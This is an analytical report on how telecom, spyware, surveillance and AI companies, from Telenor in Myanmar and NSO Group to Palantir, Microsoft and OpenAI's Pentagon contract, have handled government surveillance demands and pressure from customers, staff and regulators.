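Telenor, a Norwegian company majority-owned by the state, started a mobile network in Myanmar in 2014, when the country was becoming more democratic. By 2021 it had more than 18 million customers there. On 1 February that year the army seized power and began arresting its opponents. The army regularly asked Telenor's subsidiary for the records of particular customers, and the subsidiary handed them over.

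Telenor's subsidiary in Myanmar shared data on at least 1,253 phone numbers with the military, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, is supporting the lawsuit, so its account presents the case against Telenor. One of the numbers belonged to Zeya Thaw, a rapper and opposition politician. The military asked for his call logs on 31 October 2021. Telenor's staff judged that disclosing them would probably lead to his arrest, but the subsidiary complied. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and the regime executed him the following year. In several other cases, SOMO says, the local team referred the request to headquarters in Norway, which recommended handing over the data.

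Telenor says that the law required it to comply and that refusing would have endangered its employees. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit*, a Swedish association sued the company in Norway in April 2026, and the case is ongoing. The court has not yet decided whether Telenor is liable, and the timing of Zeya Thaw's arrest does not prove that the call logs led soldiers to him. The association is claiming €9,000 for each affected customer, or about €11 million for the known numbers. That is a small sum for a company of Telenor's size, and the claim came five years after the coup.

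Telenor gave up its revenue from Myanmar and left. It wrote off the value of its business there in May 2021, and in July it agreed to sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. It later explained that the regime was pressing operators to activate interception equipment, which would have conflicted with European sanctions and its own principles. The sale closed in March 2022.

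### Licences, secrecy and legal orders

All these companies except Nokia Siemens served many of the people governments wanted to watch, but revenue from those customers rarely prevented government access. Observers have offered three explanations: operators need a licence from the state, customers don't know what is happening, or the law leaves companies no choice. The cases only partly support each explanation.

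| Company | Needed a licence from the government asking | Customers knew at the time | Company under legal orders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies, 1945–75 | Yes | No | No | Gave copies for thirty years |
| AT&T, from 2001 | Yes | No, until 2005–06 | Not at first; orders came later | Gave access |
| Qwest, 2001–04 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | No | No | Yes | Sued, lost and complied |
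| Nokia Siemens, 2008 | No | No | No | Sold equipment |
| TeliaSonera, to 2012 | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Gave direct access |
| Vodafone Egypt, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shut down service |
| Telenor Myanmar, 2021–22 | Yes | Some suspected | Telenor says so | Gave data, then left |

A licence gives a government the most leverage over a company where officials can revoke it, or seize the network, without having to answer to an independent court. That describes Central Asia, Egypt and Myanmar fairly well. This leverage explains much less of what companies did in the United States, where the telegraph companies feared that helping the Army would break their regulator's rules, and where Qwest refused the government's request for access even though it held federal licences.

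Secrecy is a better explanation for the American cases. SHAMROCK depended on it, and Forrestal valued it enough to promise it. But secrecy wasn't necessary in Egypt, and publicity did not end the collection of American phone records in 2006. Publicity did embarrass TeliaSonera and Nokia Siemens, though the pressure probably came more from journalists and politicians than from subscribers. Even informed customers had little leverage when every operator was complying. Leaving AT&T also did not reliably keep a person's messages off its network, because internet companies pass traffic to one another.

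Legal orders explain why Yahoo complied and, if the companies' own accounts are accurate, why Vodafone and Telenor did. They cannot explain why the telegraph companies cooperated, or AT&T in 2001, because the government asked for their help voluntarily. American companies sometimes wanted an order. Company C asked for one, and the provider that preferred a court to compel it in 2006 was asking to be relieved of responsibility. An order protects a company from its customers' lawsuits and still gives the government the data, which may suit both the company and the government but not the customers.

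The companies that resisted had lawyers who thought complying might be illegal, and nobody could arrest their staff for refusing. They could also seek a court's view, or at least demand one. Qwest and Company F could refuse because the government had only made requests, while Yahoo lost after it received a binding order. Customers influenced companies indirectly, through laws that let regulators fine a company, or customers sue it, for violating customers' privacy. Under such laws, a company with 14 million customers has a great deal to lose, so its commercial success does restrain it. The 2008 immunity law weakened that restraint, because executives who receive a similar request can reasonably hope that Congress will grant immunity again.

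### Who escapes when a company leaves

Telenor left Myanmar by selling its business there to M1 Group. M1 took a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, which has links to the army and now owns most of the business, renamed ATOM. The sale included all the customer data and surveillance technology that Telenor had already installed and tested, according to SOMO's *Telenor faces legal action over human rights abuses in Myanmar*. In the judgement of SOMO, a campaign group, this gave the army unfettered access to sensitive data. Any protection that Telenor's reviews in Norway had offered certainly ended with the sale.

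People in Myanmar foresaw this. SOMO's *Telenor's role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar* describes a complaint that SOMO filed in 2021 over the sale, on behalf of 474 local civil society groups. According to SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*, a human rights defender, Ko Ye, wrote to Telenor asking it to delete his data, and Telenor refused. A subscriber could switch to a competitor, but the company would still have the record of whom he had called.

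Telenor had no good options. Staying would have meant activating the interception equipment or defying an army that was shooting protesters. Closing the network would have cut off 18 million people and might have left the masts and records to the regime anyway. Deleting the records before the sale would have protected customers best, but Telenor could have argued that this would endanger its local staff, the same reason it gives for the disclosures. The safest time to delete call logs was before the coup, when the army was not demanding them. Telia's sales of its local businesses to the Uzbek and Kazakh states raise the same difficulty, because a foreign operator leaving an authoritarian country usually needs the government to approve the buyer.

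An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers abroad can withdraw from a country by no longer answering requests from it, whereas a telephone company leaves its network behind. But stored conversations are much like Telenor's call logs, because they may contain a dissident's plans as well as the names of his friends, and a local partner that holds them will still have them after the developer leaves.

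## How have companies that live on surveillance contracts behaved?

Companies that make surveillance tools for governments have sometimes dropped a customer after bad publicity, but they have rarely left the business because of it. Those that shrank or closed mostly did so after a government cut off their suppliers, credit or export licences. Spyware makers, unlike telephone companies, have hardly any customers who would leave in protest, because they sell to the agencies that do the spying.

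### NSO Group's vetting

NSO Group, the Israeli company behind Pegasus, had revenue of about $243 million in 2020. By the end of 2023 it had 56 customers in 31 countries, all of them police, intelligence or military agencies, according to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023).

NSO Group vets each buyer before a sale. It scores the buyer's country from 1 to 100, using nine outside indices of factors such as press freedom and corruption, and refuses to sell if the score is below 25. It also keeps a list of 58 countries it will not deal with. Its contracts forbid customers to target people for their political opinions. NSO says it turned down about 10% of potential new business from 2021 to 2023 over human rights concerns. Its earlier *NSO Transparency Report* put the value of rejected sales at more than $300 million.

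NSO has cut off existing customers too. The Jerusalem Post reported that by mid-2021 the company had dropped five clients in five years, at a stated loss of $100 million. In its 2023 report, NSO counted six terminations since the start of 2021. Outsiders cannot check these figures, because NSO does not name the customers, but they are plausible for a vendor with dozens of clients.

NSO's way of learning about abuse is weak because it relies on victims to find spyware designed to avoid detection. NSO opened 12 reviews in 2020, and all but one followed a report from a whistleblower, a journalist or a campaign group. Most later allegations also came from outside the company.

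NSO says it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see whom its customers target. But in December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had full access to what the previous government collected by eavesdropping on him and other politicians then in opposition. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported that Polish prosecutors had charged nine people that week over the use of Pegasus. NSO did not respond, though it has always denied having such access. Amnesty International, which has studied NSO's internal documents, told Starks that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and monitors customers' systems.

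If Amnesty is right, NSO could police its customers much more closely than it does, but if NSO is right, its vetting protects people only until the sale. Anthropic has a similar problem with Claude Gov, since it cannot see how agencies use the model on classified systems.

NSO also defends the product itself. Pegasus reads one chosen phone at a time, much like a wiretap, and the company argues that this lets police catch terrorists who use encrypted apps without weakening encryption for everyone else. The argument is serious, but it depends on customers targeting terrorists, and a good deal of evidence shows that they often targeted other people.

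### Whom the customers chose

The best figures come from the lawsuit that Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, filed against NSO in 2019 for using a flaw in the app to infect phones. One internal document listed 1,223 targets in 51 countries, according to Calcalist's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack*. Mexico had the most with 423, followed by India with 100, Bahrain with 82 and Morocco with 69. Spain had 21, more than any other Western democracy. About 100 of the targets were journalists and human rights activists.

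That is roughly one target in twelve. The others may include many real criminals, and NSO points out that a phone's location does not identify the agency that hacked it. Even so, NSO licenses the tool only for use against terrorism and serious crime, and that use should not produce a list like this. Meta estimated that NSO earned $61.7 million from the flaw in about two years, including $21 million to $40 million in profit.

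The murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist killed in Istanbul in October 2018, did NSO Group the most damage. In March 2019 Shalev Hulio, then its chief executive, denied on American television that anyone had used the company's technology on Khashoggi or his relatives. Investigators later found that someone had hacked the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée with NSO's Pegasus spyware days after the murder, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. The company kept selling for more than two years after the interview without any serious penalty.

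### What the American blacklist did to NSO

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO and Candiru, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive American goods and technology without a licence. By default, officials refuse licences to supply either company, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

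NSO was badly placed to absorb this because it had borrowed roughly $500 million to buy out Francisco Partners, the American private equity firm that had owned most of the company. NSO defaulted on the debt, and in 2023 its creditors foreclosed on its parent company, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. In 2022, NSO had cut 100 of its 700 employees and said it would focus on sales to NATO members, according to OCCRP's *Israel* (2022). L3Harris, an American defence contractor, considered buying NSO's technology that year but gave up after the White House objected.

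NSO suffered other setbacks besides the blacklist. In July 2021 an international group of journalists published an investigation based on the leaked list of phone numbers, naming some of the people on it, and Amazon closed NSO's cloud accounts. In November Israel cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. Nobody can say exactly how much each event contributed to the decline. But in every case except the press investigation, a government or company withheld something NSO needed, and none of these events involved customers choosing to leave over human rights.

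NSO tried to get off the list through politics. It spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. That is a large sum for a company that lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and whose bank balance had fallen to $5.1 million, according to court papers described in Calcalist's *NSO seeks new trial after $168 million jury verdict in WhatsApp case*. The chief executive, Yaron Shohat, had a reason to make the company look poor, because NSO was asking the court to reduce what it owed. By October 2025, people familiar with the business said it had nearly broken even or made a slight profit.

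### A verdict worth less than the hack

A judge found NSO liable in the WhatsApp case in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million that October, about nine times the compensation. She reasoned that courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

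The remaining $4.4 million is about 7% of what Meta thinks NSO earned from the flaw. By that estimate, a vendor that expected to lose the lawsuit would still have made money from the hack. But the legal fees will have cost NSO much more than the award, and the original award could have put it out of business.

Hamilton's injunction may prove more important. It bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, and NSO had told her that such an order could force it out of business. The order took effect in January 2026 but does not bind NSO's customers. The Wire (2026) reported that Meta accused NSO of breaking it within weeks by creating test accounts and sending malicious links.

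Judge Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's evidence came from a single security engineer, who linked 23 accounts to NSO but did not explain his methods in detail because Meta feared that spyware makers would learn from them. Hamilton called this a "calculated risk" on Meta's part (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason. Firms that can catch spyware makers are reluctant to show a court how they do it, so lawsuits are a weaker threat than the size of the jury's award suggested.

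### New owners

American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, agreed to buy NSO in October 2025. The price was several tens of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. David Friedman, Donald Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. He has promised to use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers. An NSO salesman approached police departments in Los Angeles, San Diego and elsewhere from 2016 to 2018 but never closed a deal.

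In January 2026 NSO published another transparency report, in which it advertised its part in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and Britain to limit the misuse of spyware. Civil society groups accused the company of whitewashing its reputation, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

Pegasus was still being used against government critics in 2026. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded with high confidence in *Targeting Democracy* (2026) that someone had used it to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. Investigators found that at least 14 people in Serbia were targeted with advanced spyware that year, though not all of it was Pegasus. Serbia is not in NATO, so if its own agencies were responsible,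 NSO's promised focus on the alliance did not rule out the kind of customer that had got the company into trouble.

Poland is a NATO member, so membership is a poor guide to how an agency will behave. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes how victims in Europe have found it hard to get answers from their own governments, which tend to invoke national security.

### Hacking Team and FinFisher

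Hacking Team, a company based in Milan, sold governments spyware that could take over computers and phones. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, invoices and source code. Its clients had included agencies in Sudan, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, as well as police in several democracies.

Sudan's intelligence service paid Hacking Team €480,000 in 2012, half the price of a system. When United Nations experts monitoring sanctions on Sudan asked about its dealings there, the company replied that it had no current business in the country, though it had suspended the account only shortly before. After Citizen Lab found the company's spyware aimed at exiled journalists near Washington, managers discussed the findings by email and suspended support for their client, an Ethiopian agency. One complained that the agency's clumsy use of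 the product had hurt the company, but added that €700,000 was a relevant sum. The managers seem to have worried more about the exposure than the targeting, and they were soon discussing a new contract.

The leak brought Hacking Team terrible publicity and exposed its code to every antivirus firm. In 2016 Italy withdrew the company's general export licence, so it needed approval for each sale outside the European Union. An investor with Saudi links had bought a stake by then. Another Italian firm took over in 2019 and renamed the business Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky identified Memento spyware in attacks on organisations in Russia, and Memento's owner acknowledged that the spyware was his company's.

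FinFisher, a Munich company whose spyware had been found on Bahraini activists' devices, closed during a criminal investigation. In 2019 campaign groups filed a criminal complaint alleging that it had exported spyware to Turkey without a licence. A fake version of a Turkish opposition website had been used to try to install the program on protesters' phones. Prosecutors searched the company's premises in 2020 and later seized its accounts. FinFisher filed for insolvency and had ceased business by early 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers over a sale to Turkish intelligence worth about €5 million.

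The campaigners could give prosecutors a case against FinFisher, but they could not take away its customers. Prosecution required an export law and officials willing to enforce it, which European countries do not reliably have. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that European Union members were still exporting surveillance technology to countries where it had probably contributed to abuses.

### Sandvine, a firm with ordinary customers

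Unlike the spyware makers, the Canadian company Sandvine sold mostly to telephone and internet companies. They used its equipment, which inspects internet traffic, to manage congestion and bill for data. The same equipment can block websites or redirect a person to a malicious page. Francisco Partners, which still owned most of NSO, bought Sandvine in 2017.

In August 2020 Belarus cut off much of its internet as people protested against a rigged presidential election. Bloomberg reported that the government had used Sandvine equipment, supplied through a Russian contractor under a $2.5 million deal. Executives at first defended the sale to their staff, and one told them the company did not want to play "world police". American senators began asking questions. In mid-September Sandvine cancelled the deal and said the use of its product had violated human rights.

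The Belarus case seems to be only limited evidence that market accountability works. Publicity ended Sandvine's contract within weeks, but the machines stayed in the country, the contract was small, and Sandvine did not apply the same principle elsewhere. In 2023 Citizen Lab traced an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian opposition politician who planned to run for president, to Sandvine equipment in Egypt.

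The Commerce Department added Sandvine to the Entity List in February 2024, citing its role in Egyptian censorship and the targeting of dissidents. In September the company, by then under new owners, announced that it had left 32 countries, was leaving another 24, and would sell only in democracies. It also promised to spend 1% of its profits on protecting internet freedom. The department removed it from the list that October, and Sandvine later renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

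Sandvine and NSO both lost easy access to American technology. Sandvine could leave 56 countries and still sell to internet providers in democracies, a business worth more to it than Egypt. NSO had no comparable business, so it lobbied, got more time from its creditors and looked for new government buyers.

In the earlier model, a government threatens a company's commercial revenue to make it comply with a repressive request. Here the American government threatened Sandvine's commercial revenue because the company had complied with one. If the blacklist would destroy a share t of commercial revenue R, complying costs aR + S + tR, and the last term grows with the size of the ordinary business. Sandvine's private customers had done little to restrain the company by themselves, but Washington could threaten the revenue they provided, so commercial revenue did restrain Sandvine once a government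 used it as leverage.

### Palantir and American immigration enforcement

Palantir, an American company that makes software for combining and searching data, is a contract-dependent vendor by a narrow margin. In 2025 governments provided about $2.4 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue, or 54%, including about $1.9 billion from American agencies. Its sales to American businesses are growing faster than its government work.

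Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, has used Palantir software since 2014. In April 2025 it awarded the company $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. ICE skipped competitive bidding, arguing that no other supplier could deliver without unacceptable delay, so a refusal by Palantir would probably have mattered, at least for a while. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool for ICE, which maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. Some addresses come from the federal health department. The following month the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, signed a purchasing agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion.

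People disagree about whether this is repression. Enforcing immigration law is an ordinary function of government, and many Americans voted for more of it. Critics say ICE is finding people with data they gave to get medical care, and that the same system could locate people whose offence is political. Under Davenport's definition, the answer depends on how officials use the tools, and outsiders cannot see most of that use.

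Palantir says in its defence that it supplies software, does not own or collect the data, and leaves its customers to decide what to do within the law. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has gone further and argued that people who distrust ICE should want it to use more Palantir software, because the product controls and records officers' access to data. Such records would help a court or an inspector investigate, but they would not stop a search that the agency's leaders had approved.

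Objections have done Palantir little harm. More than 200 employees protested to Karp about the ICE work in 2019, and the company renewed the contract. In May 2025 thirteen former employees published a letter condemning its work for the Trump administration. Storebrand, a Norwegian investment manager, sold its shares in October 2024 over Palantir's work for Israel. The share price rose from about $76 at the start of 2025 to about $178 at the end, much as Berk and van Binsbergen would predict for a company that many other investors want to own. The founders keep just under half of the votes however many shares they sell, so the remaining shareholders have little power over them.

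The ICE money alone can't explain Palantir's loyalty. The ImmigrationOS award averages about $12 million a year over its term, or 0.3% of Palantir's 2025 revenue. But the US government as a whole provides about 41% of that revenue, and refusing ICE could put all of it at risk. Karp also appears to believe in the work. Palantir's choices matter to frontier developers because agencies can use their models through Palantir, which began offering Anthropic's Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies in 2024.

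### Clearview AI and the loss of private customers

Clearview AI, a face recognition company in New York, has moved towards dependence on the state, partly because of privacy law. It copied billions of photos from websites and social media without asking anyone. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching photos with links to where they appeared. Its client list, which leaked in early 2020, included large retailers and banks as well as police forces.

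Civil liberties groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. Clearview announced in 2020 that it would stop serving private companies, and in a 2022 settlement it accepted a permanent national ban on selling its face database to most private buyers. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois, so the lawsuit made it more reliant on police and security agencies.

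European regulators fined Clearview tens of millions of euros, and it mostly refused to pay, since it has no office there. Canada's privacy commissioners also found its practices illegal, and it stopped selling in Canada. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract with Clearview worth up to $9.2 million, partly to investigate assaults on ICE officers. Clearview argues that its photos were already public and that its facial recognition tool has helped rescue abused children. Critics reply that police can use it to name everyone in a photo of a demonstration. In 2020 Miami police used it to identify a woman accused of throwing rocks at officers during a protest. She may well have been guilty, but an officer could run the same search on a peaceful marcher.

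### Where the business goes

When a vendor fails, governments can usually find another. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 organisations and people in the spyware market across 42 countries. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert in Washington, told The Record that closing one company was like plugging one of ten holes in a boat, because its talent would go elsewhere and build the same products. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reports that NSO's Hulio has moved into artificial intelligence and stayed in business with former NSO colleagues.

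A government that switches spyware suppliers may still get a worse product for a year or two, because spyware relies on undiscovered flaws in phones, which are expensive to find. A vendor that wants American customers also has a reason to behave better than NSO did. Paragon, an Israeli competitor, has presented itself as the responsible choice. In early 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people, including journalists, that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. Paragon then stopped serving its Italian government customers, although Italian officials described the decision as mutual.

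Paragon could afford to lose Italy as a customer. An American private equity firm had bought the company in December 2024, and in August 2025 ICE lifted a hold on a $2 million contract with it.

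## Have customers, staff and investors changed what AI and cloud firms sell?

Since 2018, staff and customers have pushed AI and cloud firms to drop a military contract, stop selling face recognition to American police and tighten the terms of a Pentagon deal. Unlike spyware makers, these firms have ordinary customers and scarce engineers to lose. But the firms gave up little, and the government concerned usually kept what it wanted or found another supplier.

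### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined that September without announcing it. Some employees found out, and the news site Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud division told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

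A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required security certifications.

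Maven concerned foreign battlefields, so it was not repression in Davenport's sense, but it is the best-known case of staff forcing an AI company to give up government work. Google could easily afford to do so. Leaked emails showed that its managers expected about $15 million at first and hoped for as much as $250 million a year eventually, which was still under 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet ($137 billion). The engineers threatening to leave were much harder to replace than that income.

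Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted six years and eight months, until Google removed it in February 2025. The company had already resumed military business by December 2022, when the Pentagon gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle shares of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and a colleague explained the removal by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with the same values should work together on national security. The new principles still mention international law and human rights but no longer rule out any particular product.

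Google's staff had less power by then. The company laid off 12,000 people in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. Signing a petition had seemed fairly safe in 2018, but the firings made protest look riskier. Google has also hired or promoted thousands of people since 2018, so fewer of its staff may have joined because of the old promise.

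The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir became the main software supplier, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

### Face recognition for the police

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of their face recognition within four days of each other in June 2020. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd two weeks earlier, and millions of Americans were protesting against police violence. IBM told Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

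Campaigners had been pressing all three companies for two years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. IBM's program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none of the programs misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The American Civil Liberties Union published records showing that Amazon was marketing Rekognition to the police, and some of Amazon's own employees asked it to stop. Amazon kept defending the product until the protests made that very difficult.

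Two of the limits have proved fairly durable. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft changed the terms of its service for using OpenAI's models to ban face recognition by American police. IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 reporters found that the company had won a £54.7 million contract to build a system for the British Home Office that would let police and immigration officers match faces. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance.

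None of the three companies gave up much revenue. Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid it about $7 a month. In the earlier model, the value of the contract was close to zero, so very little pressure was enough to make stopping sales the cheaper choice. Police forces could still buy face recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI.

Amazon's pause was also narrow. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for items such as weapons. Amazon said the pause allowed this because it covered only face matching.

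### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The unit had about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or some 200 million hours of audio, on servers in the Netherlands. People from the unit said officers used the recordings to choose bombing targets in Gaza and to find reasons to detain people in the West Bank. The West Bank is not Israeli territory, but Israel's army governs much of it, so using residents' calls to detain them is close to the domestic repression Davenport describes.

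Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

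Staff had been protesting for more than a year. A group called No Azure for Apartheid interrupted company events, camped at the headquarters and occupied Smith's office in August. Microsoft fired several of the protesters. The protests alone did not produce the decision, since Microsoft acted only seven weeks after the journalists had provided specific facts. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said that Microsoft does not look at its customers' content. The company confirmed parts of the story from its own business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore have noticed something odd earlier, but those records could not have shown that the files held Palestinians' calls.

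Microsoft's decision seems to have had little effect on the unit. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The newspaper later reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from cutting off the Israeli government, even if the government breaks their terms of service. Microsoft also kept its other business with the Israeli military.

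### The ChatGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models on its classified network. A few hours earlier, the Trump administration had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman had publicly sided with Anthropic, so the timing looked bad. He said OpenAI's deal contained the same limits, and the company published some of the terms the next day.

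Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday than on Friday, and one-star reviews rose by 775%, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but it had been climbing for weeks. It was 42nd in Apple's store before its Super Bowl advertisements in early February and had stayed in the top ten since, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The boycott therefore probably explains only the last few places of Claude's rise.

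It is hard to tell from these percentages how many people left, because Lee gives no totals and the most alarming figures compare a Saturday with a Friday. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but people may use it less at weekends anyway, and the number was only 2% lower than a week before. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Campaigners calling themselves QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That total included people who had only shared news of the boycott, and even 2.5 million people would be about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

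Losing a small share of subscribers could still have outweighed the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. A standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, so about 830,000 cancellations lasting a year would have cost OpenAI the full amount. That was about one in 60 of its paying subscribers, who numbered a little over 50 million at the time.

OpenAI's staff objected too. Before the deal, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. On Monday he told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop*. By then he had asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, to rework the contract.

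### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI's terms, published on the Saturday, let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". They ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. That left a large gap, because American agencies can buy people's location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers, and do not necessarily regard such data as private. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant and with its lawyers' approval, as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reported.

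On 2 March OpenAI added two clauses, published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

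The March wording is a real improvement. In February, an officer could have argued that the contract allowed feeding purchased location records into the model to follow a protest organiser. That would be much harder to argue under the March wording, which explicitly mentions purchased data, but several gaps remain.

The word "intentionally" leaves room for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. An agency that targets a foreigner's messages also collects the messages of Americans who write to that person, and the government considers this lawful. A later search through those messages might not count as intentional surveillance of Americans either. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

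"Consistent with applicable laws" may only confirm that the ban fits the law, or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids, in which case the clause adds nothing. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that the laws and policies cited in the contract could change. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to them as they stood when it was agreed, so relaxing a policy later would not weaken the contract. That would be valuable protection, but the published clauses do not clearly say so for every law they cite.

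Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" to compile files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. The published clauses do not define the term, and they protect only "U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student on a visa who joins a protest may have no protection.

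The promise about the NSA only delays the agency's access. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. Carson did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies at all, because the Pentagon was using AI for intelligence in its war with Iran.

OpenAI's practical controls may matter more than its wording. The company says that the Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, that OpenAI runs and can update the software that screens requests, and that its security-cleared engineers work with the department. Anthropic had no comparable view of how agencies used Claude Gov. But a request to trace a suspected foreign agent's movements may look the same as one to trace an opposition activist's, and an engineer would need context to tell them apart. OpenAI says it could end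 the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The Intercept, citing CNBC, reported that Altman told staff Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

### What the Pentagon signed

Axios reported on 3 March that the Pentagon had not yet signed the March wording, and it is unclear whether it ever did. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon thought the clauses described what it was already doing, then public pressure had won a concession that required no change from the government.

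The new wording amended a one-year contract from June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The original term therefore ended in mid-2026, and any protection in the clauses would have lasted beyond that only if it carried over into whatever replaced the contract.

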